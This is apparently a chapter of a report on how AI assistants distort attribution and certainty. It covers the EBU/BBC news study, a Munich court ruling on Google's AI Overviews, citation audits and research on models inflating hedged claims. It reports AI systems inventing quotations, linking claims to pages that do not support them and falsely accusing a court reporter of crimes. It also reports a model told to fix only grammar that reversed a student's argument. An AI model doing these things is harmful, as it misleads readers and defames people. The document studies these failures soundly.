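The wide range between broadcasters, from 1% to 17%, is another reason for caution. Each broadcaster rated only about 30 answers per assistant, and the organisers say that differences in how journalists applied the scale probably explain some of the variation. The journalists were well placed to notice distortions of their own reporting, but they also worked for organisations with an interest in the result, since the EBU used the study to call for more control over how AI companies use its members' content.

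### When the lost words are a quotation

Quotation marks are a strong kind of attribution because they indicate the speaker's exact words. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which also used the fewest quotations.

The German broadcaster ZDF had quoted the European Parliament as saying that the criteria for joining the European Union "are not up for negotiation". In an answer about whether Türkiye is in the EU, Perplexity gave the quotation without mentioning the Parliament and changed the ending to say that the criteria "remain unmet". This turned the Parliament's statement of principle into an unattributed finding about Türkiye, still in quotation marks.

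Perplexity's answer to a BBC question about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham contained two quotations that the journalists could not find anywhere, and a third that differed from the original. The answer still attributed the third quotation to the union's general secretary, but it changed her phrase "savage pay cuts" to the less angry "drastic pay reductions".

The opposite mistake is to copy somebody's words without quotation marks. The American broadcaster NPR found this in an answer from Perplexity about why Volodymyr Zelensky doesn't wear suits. Readers then can't tell which phrases are somebody else's and which are the assistant's.

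### Signs of improvement

The BBC had run a similar test alone in December 2024, so the organisers could compare its results over about six months. The share of answers that had significant problems distinguishing opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. All four assistants improved, and Copilot and Gemini improved most.

This comparison is rough because the first round had only 362 answers and the second 237, and the EBU notes small differences in method. The BBC also tested paid or business versions of some assistants in the first round and free versions in the second. The 3% is for one English-language broadcaster, and the average across all broadcasters was twice as high. Still, a fall to a quarter of the earlier rate is hard to dismiss. These rates describe the assistants of mid-2025, when the free version of ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced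 both.

### How the toolkit classifies these errors

Alongside the study, the BBC and EBU published a guide to the errors, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). One of its two categories for problems with opinions, "Failure to adequately signpost opinion", covers answers that present an opinion without clearly marking it as one. The toolkit's examples are Copilot's answers about NATO and tariffs.

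The second is "Misleading or incorrect attribution of opinion". It covers opinions assigned to the wrong person or organisation, and inaccurate descriptions of a view or its holder. It also covers attribution that is vague, generic or absent, if that makes the answer worse. A missing attribution could therefore fall into either category. One sensible way to divide them is to count it as a signposting problem when nothing shows that a sentence is an opinion, and as an attribution problem when the reader can see that it is an opinion but not whose, as with "is seen as".

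Both categories are about opinions, so taken literally they leave out factual claims such as the bookkeeper's accusation that the treasurer forged the signatures. Yet a summary that drops the bookkeeper does as much damage as one that drops a critic's name. The journalists seem to have counted disputed factual claims as opinions, since they included the White House's account of the tariffs. A journalist who took "opinion" literally would not have counted it, which may be part of the reason the broadcasters' rates differ so much.

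The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* puts some blurred attributions in other categories. In an answer for SVT about why Ukraine can't join NATO, Perplexity mentioned two claims without making clear that they came from opposing sides of the war: that a country cannot join during a war, and that the prospect of Ukraine's membership was a reason for the invasion. The toolkit says that this "blurs who is asserting what", but classifies it as missing context.

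### Restated allegations and the law

Journalists attribute accusations partly because the people they write about may sue, but attribution is not a full defence in English or American law. Under the repetition rule, someone who repeats a libel (a published statement that unjustly damages a person's reputation) is generally as liable as if they had made it. A newspaper that prints "The bookkeeper alleges that the treasurer forged two signatures" can't defend itself just by proving that the bookkeeper said so. It has to show that the treasurer forged them, or find another defence.

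Legal defences for repeating an accusation often depend on keeping the attribution. The best known protects fair and accurate reports of court proceedings, so a newspaper can report what a witness said in court even if the witness was wrong. But if it states the witness's accusation as fact, it is no longer reporting the proceedings accurately. A writer can therefore lose a defence by endorsing a claim, although describing the claim without endorsing it doesn't guarantee protection.

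In LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May, the Munich Regional Court I had to decide who is responsible when a language model writes a damaging sentence. It issued an interim injunction against Google over two AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's model writes for its search page. The search had combined the name of a publisher's online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The first overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. The publisher and a related company sued.

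The ruling rested mainly on misattribution rather than lost attribution, because the overviews assigned one company's conduct to another. They linked the publishers to other companies and to those companies' alleged practices, but none of the pages that Google listed as sources made that connection. The first source, a law firm's warning about another business, didn't mention the publishers. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" and finds the court's theory of liability more remarkable. The judges held that the overviews were Google's own statements because the overviews summarised and evaluated the results in their own words and under their own headings.

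Another part of the ruling is closer to attribution loss. The first overview also stated that the company went on demanding money from customers who had paid, failed to unlock digital content and ignored written enquiries. Google argued that customers had made similar complaints on review sites and forums. The judges replied that a few reviews by unknown users did not prove the complaints, and that Google had made the claims its own by turning them into new sentences. They also held that Google had to prove such damaging claims. As under the repetition rule, Google could not do this just by showing that somebody had complained.

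If Google's account of where the claims came from is right, this is attribution loss, because customers' complaints became flat statements about a company. But the court did not fault Google for leaving out "customers say". Its order forbids Google from either asserting or spreading the claims, which suggests that attributing them might not have been enough. The order covers only the claims as they appeared in the two overviews, so the court didn't have to decide whether a version that attributed them to reviewers would have been lawful.

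The overviews contain several kinds of attribution loss that the judges didn't analyse as such. The second overview reports that "many of those affected" complain of unclear invoices, but the numbered list below states without attribution that unexpected invoices arrive after supposed phone calls. The list is in the indicative, though the German subjunctive could have kept the attribution. LG München I's judgment uses the subjunctive in sentence after sentence when it sets out the publishers' case, which marks each statement as their submission and not the court's finding.

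The first overview also puts an accusation into a noun phrase, which changes from "the alleged scam" in a heading in the middle to "a known scam" in the last sentence, where it is described as selling subscriptions in a dubious way and collecting debts. The publishers asked the court to forbid the claim that they did these things. The court refused, saying the statement did not appear in either overview and was at most a conclusion readers might draw. But the last sentence of the first overview uses almost exactly the words of that claim. Its grammatical subject is the scam, not the company, which may be why the judges did not count it.

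The court was stricter when the text left unclear who held a view. The first overview said that the business was "known for" dubious practices and "often perceived as a scam", without saying by whom. The court took "known for" to include the factual claim that a fairly large number of people know of such practices.

Google also argued that sensible users can see the links and know they have to check what an AI system writes. The court compared the overviews to headlines on a magazine cover, which can be unlawful if readers can understand them on their own, even if the article inside corrects them. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

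The court classed the sentence about dubious practices as an opinion overall. German law gives opinions wide protection, but the court gave this one less weight, partly because its factual basis was untrue and partly because it came from an algorithm and did not express a conviction anyone at Google held. Google could therefore claim only limited protection for the opinion, even though it was responsible for it as its own statement.

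Google rejects the idea that it is speaking for itself, and told The Decoder that its AI Overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). According to the news report *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, the ruling was not yet final and Google said it would appeal.

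## Claims and quotations given to the wrong source

In the Munich case, Google's overviews misattributed other companies' alleged practices to the publishers. Misattribution can be harder to notice than a missing attribution, because the sentence still attributes the words or actions to someone.

The next invented news item is about an inquiry into a ferry accident.

> The harbour master said the ferry had sailed with too many passengers. The ferry's engineer said that the steering had failed, and that he had warned the owners about it twice. Anna Reid, a steward, said the captain had altered the passenger list.

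A summary could misattribute parts of this item in at least five ways.

| What goes wrong | What the summary contains |
|---|---|
| Wrong speaker | The engineer said the ferry had sailed with too many passengers. |
| Two speakers merged | The harbour master and the engineer said the ferry was overloaded and its steering had failed. |
| Paraphrase in quotation marks | The engineer said, "I told them twice that the steering was dangerous." |
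| Reporter of an act named as its author | Anna Reid altered the passenger list. |
| Citation to a page that does not carry the claim | The engineer said the steering had failed (with a link to the ferry timetable). |

Naming the wrong speaker can change what kind of evidence a claim is. The harbour master's remark about passengers is an outsider's criticism, but it would look like an admission by one of the crew if it were attributed to the engineer. Merging the speakers makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because two witnesses then seem to agree on both explanations of the accident, while in the item each explanation rests on one person's word.

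The made-up quotation has the right speaker and roughly the right meaning, but the item doesn't quote the engineer's warning. If he had told the owners only that the steering felt stiff, the summary would make him look like a liar. The EBU and BBC journalists found quotations like this in real answers.

### A court reporter accused of crimes he had covered

The sentence about Anna Reid does the most harm because it presents a witness as the culprit. Something similar seems to have happened to Martin Bernklau, a veteran German court reporter. According to The Decoder, citing the German public broadcaster SWR, he typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot to see how it would present articles from his culture blog. Copilot falsely said that he had been convicted of child abuse and of exploiting dependants, had escaped from a psychiatric hospital, and had preyed on grieving women as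 an undertaker.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, says that Bernklau had covered several of these crimes as a journalist. It also says that Copilot gave out his contact details and that the accusations reappeared after Microsoft tried to remove them.

The likely explanation is that the reporter's name appears beside the crimes in his own court reports. A model that has learned which names and crimes occur together, but not who did what, could easily attribute the crimes to him. This is only an inference from the pattern of the accusations, and one case can't show how often such errors happen. But if the explanation is right, the same could happen to anyone whose name regularly appears near other people's crimes, including judges, lawyers and researchers who study abuse.

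In a milder version of this error, a model attributes an opinion to someone who only reported it. Gemini, for example, counted the broadcaster SVT among Viktor Orbán's critics.

### Who said what in a meeting

News summarisers used to concentrate on events and mostly ignored what people said about them. In response, Gangi Reddy, Elfardy and colleagues (2022, *SUMREN*) built an early test set of 745 summaries, each covering one speaker's statements about a news event. More recent work on statements credited to the wrong speaker mostly concerns meetings and conversations, where several people discuss the same subject and often refer to one another as "he" or "she".

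Some of these errors occur before the text reaches a language model. Meeting software first transcribes the recording and divides it into segments, each labelled with a speaker's name. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes how one person's short remark can end up in the same segment as someone else's longer one. If the harbour master spoke for a minute and the engineer then cut in with "No, it was the steering", the transcript could attribute the engineer's words to the harbour master. A summary that repeated this mistake would match the transcript, so only someone who had attended the meeting or heard the recording could catch it.

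When several people discuss one topic, the model may also summarise their contributions so generally that the differences between them disappear. In response, the developers of the correction system changed their instructions to the model to ask for more specific words and discourage near-identical summaries for different speakers.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) looked for statements by meeting assistants that the meeting did not support. It found 1,049 such failures across three OpenAI models. Of these, 168 (16%) named the wrong speaker, the third most common kind of failure.

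| Model | Wrong speakers as a share of the model's failures | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 10.7% | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.5% | 47 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 19.5% | 102 |

The numbers in the last column are calculated from the paper's percentages and totals. They differ between the models much more than the shares do, because the search found about three times as many failures of all kinds in GPT-4.1-mini as in GPT-5.2-chat. But they don't measure how often each model names the wrong speaker, because a search for failures doesn't need to count correct answers. The numbers would be comparable only if the search had been equally intensive for both models.

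Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, come closer to measuring a rate because they checked every summary in a sample. They used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to summarise conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Two annotators checked each summary for ten kinds of error, and the researchers settled any disagreements. After removing a few poor examples, they had 192 summaries.

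One of the ten errors is speaker misattribution, where a summary swaps or confuses the speakers. For example, the person says that a recipe sounds delicious, and the summary attributes the remark to the assistant. About 24% of the summaries had at least one error from the group that includes speaker misattribution. Only two kinds of error in that group seem to have occurred, confused speakers and conversational turns in the wrong order, so the rate for confused speakers alone is at most 24% and probably lower.

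Ramnath and colleagues treat attribution loss as a separate error, which they call "viewpoint distortion", and found it in 20.8% of the summaries. They consider it a subjective error that is acceptable when little is at stake but a problem in, for instance, a bank's record of a call with a customer.

The two speakers in these conversations had very different roles, so they should have been easier to tell apart than eight colleagues in a meeting. But the summaries all came from one model, and a newer one might do better.

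The researchers also tested whether language models could find the errors. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty summaries a model flags and the share of sound ones it passes. Guessing scores about 50%. For speaker misattribution, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73%, GPT-5 scored 71%, and the other two models scored 70% and 59%. Automatic counts of wrong speakers therefore need some caution, including those in *Evaluation-as-Search*, which used a language model to classify its failures.

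### A right name beside a wrong link

Citing the wrong page and naming the wrong speaker are separate errors. If an engineer told an inquiry that a ferry's steering had failed, a model could credit the engineer but link to the ferry timetable, or link to the inquiry's record but credit the harbour master.

The two errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. Someone who follows the link to the timetable will see at once that something is wrong, and can look for the engineer's evidence elsewhere. The link to the inquiry's record leads to a passage about the steering, so a reader who doesn't check who was speaking may accept the citation. Software that looks only for the claim about the steering would also miss the error. A good score on a citation test therefore doesn't show that a model names the right speakers.

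### The Tow Center test

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, was an early test of citations by AI search tools. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar, of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, picked ten articles at random from each of 20 publishers. From each article they chose an excerpt for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. They gave every excerpt to eight AI search tools, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Then they judged by hand whether each answer had the right article, publisher and link.

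Together, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. DeepSeek attributed the excerpt to the wrong source 115 times out of 200. Grok 3's main problem was broken links, with 154 of its 200 citations leading to error pages, often even when it had identified the article correctly. Copilot declined more queries than it answered, but the other tools were more likely to give a wrong answer than to respond that they couldn't find the article.

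The tools sometimes linked to a copy of an article on another site, such as Yahoo News. Perplexity Pro did this for three of the ten Texas Tribune excerpts. Whether this is misattribution depends on what the citation is for. A reader can still check the words on the linked page, but the credit and the visit go to the wrong outlet.

The results agree with an earlier test of ChatGPT alone. Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT Misrepresents Publisher Content* reports that ChatGPT gave partly or wholly wrong answers for 153 of 200 quotations in that test.

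Still, these rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary answer has a bad citation. Few people paste in an excerpt to find out where it came from, and most ask a question and get an answer with links. Some of the publishers had also blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, so a tool may have had no access to the original. It could still have said that it didn't know, but it might do better when it starts from a page it can read. The researchers also ran each query only once, and they tested the tools as they were in February 2025.

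### Google's AI Overviews

Later studies start from a model's own text and check whether the cited pages support it. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. A language model broke the overviews into short factual claims and compared each claim with the text of the pages the overview cited.

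Of the 98,020 checkable claims, 11.0% lacked proper support. Most of these (7.0% of the total) were not mentioned on any cited page. For example, one overview said that Coachella tickets were available on AXS, but its sources named only other sellers. Another 2.7% contradicted a cited page, such as a statement that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, when the sources described a flyby. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another. These claims aren't really misattributed, since at least one cited page supports each of them, and excluding them lowers the rate to 9.6%.

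The errors were spread widely, and only 42% of the overviews had support for every claim.

Two people checked 100 of the language model's verdicts and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model had overrated the support for the claim. The 11% could still be too high, because Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from social media and video sites, which the overviews often cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the 11%, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers collected them.

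However, the 11% could be too low as a measure of citation errors, because Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all the pages the overview cited, not just the one linked to that claim. Suppose an overview includes the claim that the ferry's steering failed and links it to the timetable, but cites the inquiry's record further down. The claim would pass even though its own link doesn't support it. The study also provides little evidence about attribution within sentences, because the researchers wanted claims about the world, not claims about the sources themselves.

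*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports much worse results for the same product. It compared statements in 3,474 overviews on medical topics with the text cited for them. Of the 12,175 statements that had a citation and could be scored, only 47.1% passed. The checking software was stricter than human readers, so the researchers estimated that the true figure was 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). Of all the statements in the overviews, 20.8% were factual but had no citation.

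Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found support for 94.8% of claims about health. Their health sample was small, at 74 overviews, and the two studies used different searches and checking software. Part of the gap is probably also because checking a statement against its own citation is a harder test than checking it against every page in the list. If so, many of the overviews' claims are supported by a cited page other than the one linked nearest to them.

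### Research reports with links

Deep research agents are AI tools that search the web many times and then write a long report with links. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write such reports in response to 130 research questions. For each sentence and the page it cited, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model did the last two checks, and the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements to calibrate it.

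For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the share of pairs that passed the third check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who checked only whether a few links looked sensible would therefore overestimate the report's reliability.

Parts of the method probably make the results look worse than they are. If a paragraph has a single link at the end, the software applies it to all the preceding sentences without links, though it may apply only to the last one. The software also checks each page separately, so a sentence that takes a date from one page and a place from another could fail against both. A pairing of a sentence and a page also fails if the judge is uncertain, so a failure doesn't always mean that the page lacks the claim.

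The rates from these four studies are not comparable, because each counts something different.

| Source | What it counts | What it checks against | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Journalism Review | Answers that identify the source of an excerpt | The original article, its publisher and its web address | Over 60% (37% to 94% by tool) |
| Xu and colleagues | Single claims in Google's overviews | All the cited pages that the researchers could collect | 11% |
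| *Does the Citation Matter?* | Statements with citations in medical overviews | The text cited for that statement | 53%, or about 43% after correction |
| Onweller and colleagues | Pairs of a sentence and a link in research reports | The page behind that link | 23% to 61% for the 11 models above |

Comparisons within one study are safer. In one such comparison, Onweller and colleagues varied how many times an agent could use its tools, from 2 to 150. As the limit rose, the share of sentences that the cited page supported fell from 79% to 17% with GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% with Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages, so the agents were finding suitable sources but matching facts to them less accurately. The researchers suspect that the models lose track of which fact came from which page as the number of pages grows. The experiment doesn't test that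 explanation directly and can't rule out others, such as agents citing pages they never opened.

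## Hedges removed, strengthened or added in rewriting

A summary can name the right speaker and link to the right page but still misstate how sure the speaker was. In one chain of rewrites, a language model made small changes that turned a radiologist's possible finding into a definite one. The chest X-ray report said there "could be" tiny pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs). The model changed this to say that effusions "may be present", and then that they "are present".

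This example comes from *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which measures how often models change the certainty of a claim when asked only for a paraphrase, a simpler version or a news sentence.

### Counting changes in certainty

Belem and colleagues start from an imaginary function, c, that gives any text a certainty score between 0 and 1. The certainty difference between a source and a model's output is then:

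δ = c(output) − c(source)

If δ is zero, the output preserves the source's certainty. A positive δ is inflation and a negative δ is deflation. The certainty distortion rate is the share of examples with a nonzero δ, so it equals the inflation rate plus the deflation rate.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote scientific findings as news, it made 49.6% of them sound more certain and 25.2% less certain, so it strengthened about two findings for every one it weakened. It left the certainty of the remaining quarter unchanged.

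The rate measures how often certainty changes but not by how much. Replacing "may" with "is" counts the same as a barely noticeable change of verb.

Nobody has the function c, though some classifiers score the certainty of one text at a time. The ones the researchers tried were bad at detecting inflation. One gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" that the liver matters in a disease, and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" the idea.

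The researchers therefore had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare each source directly with its rewrite. The judge saw them as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which was the source, and chose one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. It judged every pair twice, once in each order. If the two answers favoured different texts, the researchers counted the pair as unchanged. If the answers differed only in degree, they used the weaker one.

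### What five models did to single sentences

Five models rewrote 397 one-sentence findings from research papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences were chosen because they expressed uncertainty. The models paraphrased the scientific findings and rewrote them as if for the *New York Times*. They paraphrased the X-ray sentences and simplified them for patients. The table gives the share of outputs that were more or less certain than the source.

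| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Rewriting text as news caused the most distortion. In one source sentence, studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate. Claude, Gemini and Qwen wrote that scientists or researchers "have discovered" this, while GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence". Because "discover" is a factive verb, the three altered versions present the conclusion as fact, while the source claimed only evidence for it.

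The instructions may have contributed to these rates. The news prompt asked for a sentence suitable for publication and did not ask the model to preserve the meaning. The prompt for paraphrasing scientific findings told models to avoid copying phrases from the source. That instruction also covers hedges such as "suggests that", which has few alternatives of exactly the same strength.

Some of the gap between science and medicine could also come from the wording of the prompts. The X-ray paraphrase prompt did not forbid copying, and the simplification prompt told models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations.

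### Hedged claims and confident ones

Belem and colleagues also ranked the source sentences by certainty, again using GPT-5.4 mini, and compared how the models treated the least certain quarter and the most certain quarter. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano inflated 50% to 75% of the most hedged scientific findings but deflated only 20% to 50% of the most confident ones. For X-ray sentences, the models inflated 25% to 30% of the hedged group and, apart from Llama, rarely deflated the confident group.

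Some imbalance is unavoidable, because a heavily hedged sentence has plenty of room to become firmer. The researchers argue that this can't be the whole explanation, since the two groups are the same size and confident sentences have room to become weaker. But groups of the same size don't necessarily have the same room to change. In the examples they print from the X-ray ranking, the most confident statement scores about seven times as high as a typical one from the middle, while the most hedged scores less than a hundredth as high as the typical one. A model that pulled every sentence towards ordinary wording might therefore strengthen claims more often than it weakened them, even without a bias towards confidence.

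That account doesn't fit every case. Claude and Gemini also inflated about 20% of the scientific findings that were already confident. For example, one source reported that three in four participants "perceived" some advertisements to breach an advertising code. Claude wrote that they "identified" the advertisements as violating it, which implies that the participants were right rather than just reporting what they thought.

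### Repeated rewriting

Text often passes through a model more than once, such as when someone summarises an email that was itself a summary. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output for five rounds and compared every version with the original.

For scientific findings, most of the distortion appeared in the first round and the rates then levelled off. For X-ray sentences, inflation kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. Deflation stayed almost flat and was below 15% for every model except Llama.

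The X-ray sentences contained 4.84 epistemic markers per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. This would allow the hedging to weaken gradually, as in the change from "could be" to "are present", but the researchers point out that the two kinds of text also differ in other ways.

They also tested whether random word selection caused the distortion. A model normally picks each word at random from the likely candidates, so it might drop a "may" by chance. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word, raised distortion in the scientific tasks by 9% to 20%, and most of the additional changes were inflation. The firmer wording is therefore often the more probable one for the model.

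### Larger models and claims that came out weaker

Deflation gets less attention than inflation, but it also misinforms readers. In one of the study's examples, the source says that longer exercise sessions are "recommended" as a person's fitness improves, but the rewrite says "It is suggested", so a patient could reasonably think the longer sessions are optional. Like over-attribution, deflation can also make a well-supported result look like an open question.

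Belem and colleagues report that most of the five models inflated 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated. On scientific findings, however, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama inflated and deflated about equally often, and on X-ray sentences Llama deflated more often than it inflated. The researchers then tested larger models from three of the families on two tasks. They published rates for total distortion and inflation, so the deflation rates below are total distortion minus inflation.

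| Model | News: inflated | News: deflated | X-ray paraphrase: inflated | X-ray paraphrase: deflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
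| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

When rewriting news, the smallest and largest GPT models distorted nearly the same number of findings in total, but the direction of the distortion differed. GPT-5.4 weakened twice as many findings as it strengthened. Larger Claude models strengthened fewer findings than smaller ones and weakened about as many. Sonnet 4.6 weakened more X-ray sentences than it strengthened, while the smaller Haiku and the larger Opus did the reverse. Model size therefore doesn't predict the direction of the error. The experiments ran from March to May 2026 and don't cover models released since.

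The general tendency to inflate certainty also depends on the task. Averaged across the original five models, scientific paraphrases were more certain than the source in 26.7% of cases and less certain in 23.9%. In news rewriting, the figures were 39.7% and 24.6%. Most of the overall shift towards certainty in the scientific results therefore comes from the news rewriting task.

### Whole documents

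Belem and colleagues also gave the five models 500 abstracts of papers from 2020, to paraphrase or summarise in one sentence, and the full findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The judge matched each claim in the original to its counterpart in the rewrite, then compared their certainty.

The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the matched claims from abstracts, and they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. For X-ray reports, where the judge compared sentences, certainty changed in only 2% to 5%. In these reports, three of the five models raised certainty more than twice as often as they lowered it, but Llama raised and lowered it about equally often.

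These rates look much better than those for single sentences, but they are not directly comparable. The judge scored only claims that appeared in both versions, so a summary that left out a hedged finding would not raise the rate. A typical X-ray report is also mostly plain description, with few hedges to remove. The researchers did not check this version of the judge against human ratings, so they call the document results initial evidence.

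### How far to trust the judge

People often disagree about which of two sentences is more certain. Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare 240 pairs of sources and rewrites, with about 11 ratings per pair. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The judge still followed the average opinion better than most individuals did. Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put the pairs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The judge's tau with the consensus was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the average annotator against the consensus of the others. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one more annotator, but these results don't show that any single verdict is reliable.

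A separate test suggests that the judge detects deliberate changes well but is less reliable when nothing has changed. The researchers edited scientific findings to make them weaker, stronger or equally certain, and tried the judge on 100 pairs of each kind. It detected 99 of the weakened versions and 91 of the strengthened ones, but it also reported a change in 13 of the pairs meant to be equal, not counting those where its answer depended on the order of the two versions. The test used an earlier version of the prompt, and some of the supposedly equal pairs may have differed slightly. If the final judge makes similar mistakes, false alarms could account for most of the lowest rates for single sentences, 11% to 13%, but not for the rates of 50% or more.

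Most of the detected changes are small. Here are the rates for news rewriting under different ways of counting.

| What counts as distortion | Range across the five models |
|---|---|
| The judge finds any difference | 44.3% to 75.3% |
| An older classifier finds a difference | 28.7% to 41.8% |
| The judge calls one version clearly more certain | 4.3% to 15.6% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 75%" uses the first definition. The third row is probably a better guide to how often a rewrite would seriously mislead a reader about a finding. Under that row's stricter definition, four of the five models still inflated more than they deflated, by ratios of 1.4 to 1.8.

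The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, also belongs to the same family as some of the models it judged, so its ratings might be biased towards their style. It was itself one of those models, and had the lowest distortion rates in the family. But the older classifier, which the researchers trained on human ratings, also gave it lower rates than GPT-5.4 nano on both tasks in the larger table, and classified more of its news findings as weakened than as strengthened. Such bias is therefore unlikely to explain those results.

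The classifier's results cast doubt on one of the exceptions, the judge's finding that Llama weakened X-ray sentences more often than it strengthened them. The classifier labeled 11.8% of the paraphrases as strengthened and 1.2% as weakened. In the tests on edited findings, similar classifiers detected weakening much better than strengthening, so this one should have picked up frequent weakening by Llama.

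Shortening explains only part of the inflation. Shorter outputs were more likely to be inflated, since cutting "may" or "the evidence suggests" saves words. But several models still inflated 45% to 55% of the news rewrites that were within one word of the source's length.

### Exaggeration by press officers and journalists

People also strengthen claims when they rewrite them. In *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the research papers they described and with 668 news stories. Among the releases relevant to each question, 40% gave more direct advice than the paper, 33% made a stronger causal claim from a correlation, and 36% drew stronger conclusions about humans from research on animals, cells or simulations.

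They rated causal claims on a seven-step scale. The upper steps, from "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" through "can increase" to "increases", differ in certainty. Changing a lower step, "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates", to "increases" changes the claim itself, because two things can be associated without one causing the other. The 33% is therefore not a rate of lost hedges and can't be compared with the distortion rates for models.

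Much of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press release. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories overstated it too, compared with 18% when the release did not. According to Sumner and colleagues, an earlier study of cancer genetics by Brechman, Lee and Cappella found that about two thirds of the claims in press releases were at least as deterministic as those in the news. Similarly, in the chains of scientific paraphrases, most of the distortion came from the first rewrite.

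A replication, *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, again found that causal exaggeration in the news usually accompanied exaggeration in the release (82%). The pattern is less clear for advice, which news stories exaggerated in 49% of cases when the release had done so and 60% when it had not, a difference that could easily be chance.

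The rates also vary with who writes the release. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) studied releases from journals instead of universities. It found exaggerated advice in 23% and exaggerated causal claims in 21%, according to *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that causal overstatement in press releases declined after the 2014 study, though the study may not have caused the decline.

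Belem and colleagues provide the closest comparison between people and models, using news sentences by human writers about the same 397 findings. Their judge found a change of certainty in 23.9% of the human-written sentences, about half the rate of the best of the five models. The researchers warn that this is not a controlled comparison, because the human writers had other goals and may have known more about the research than a single sentence conveys.

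Another reason for caution is that the 23.9% may make the journalists look more accurate than they are. The researchers kept only findings whose news version scored at least 4 out of 5 for how well it matched. A journalist's sentence that greatly changed the claim would probably have scored lower and been excluded, whereas the models' rewrites were not filtered this way. Even so, the figure makes it harder to argue that the models are merely copying the average habits of science reporters.

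### When a writer asks for help with a draft

When people use a model to edit their own writing, it can remove their hedges. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" because the cars' benefits did not outweigh their drawbacks. A Claude Haiku model that was told to correct only the grammar removed "perhaps", added that America would not be ready "until we can implement them efficiently", and reversed the student's reason to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

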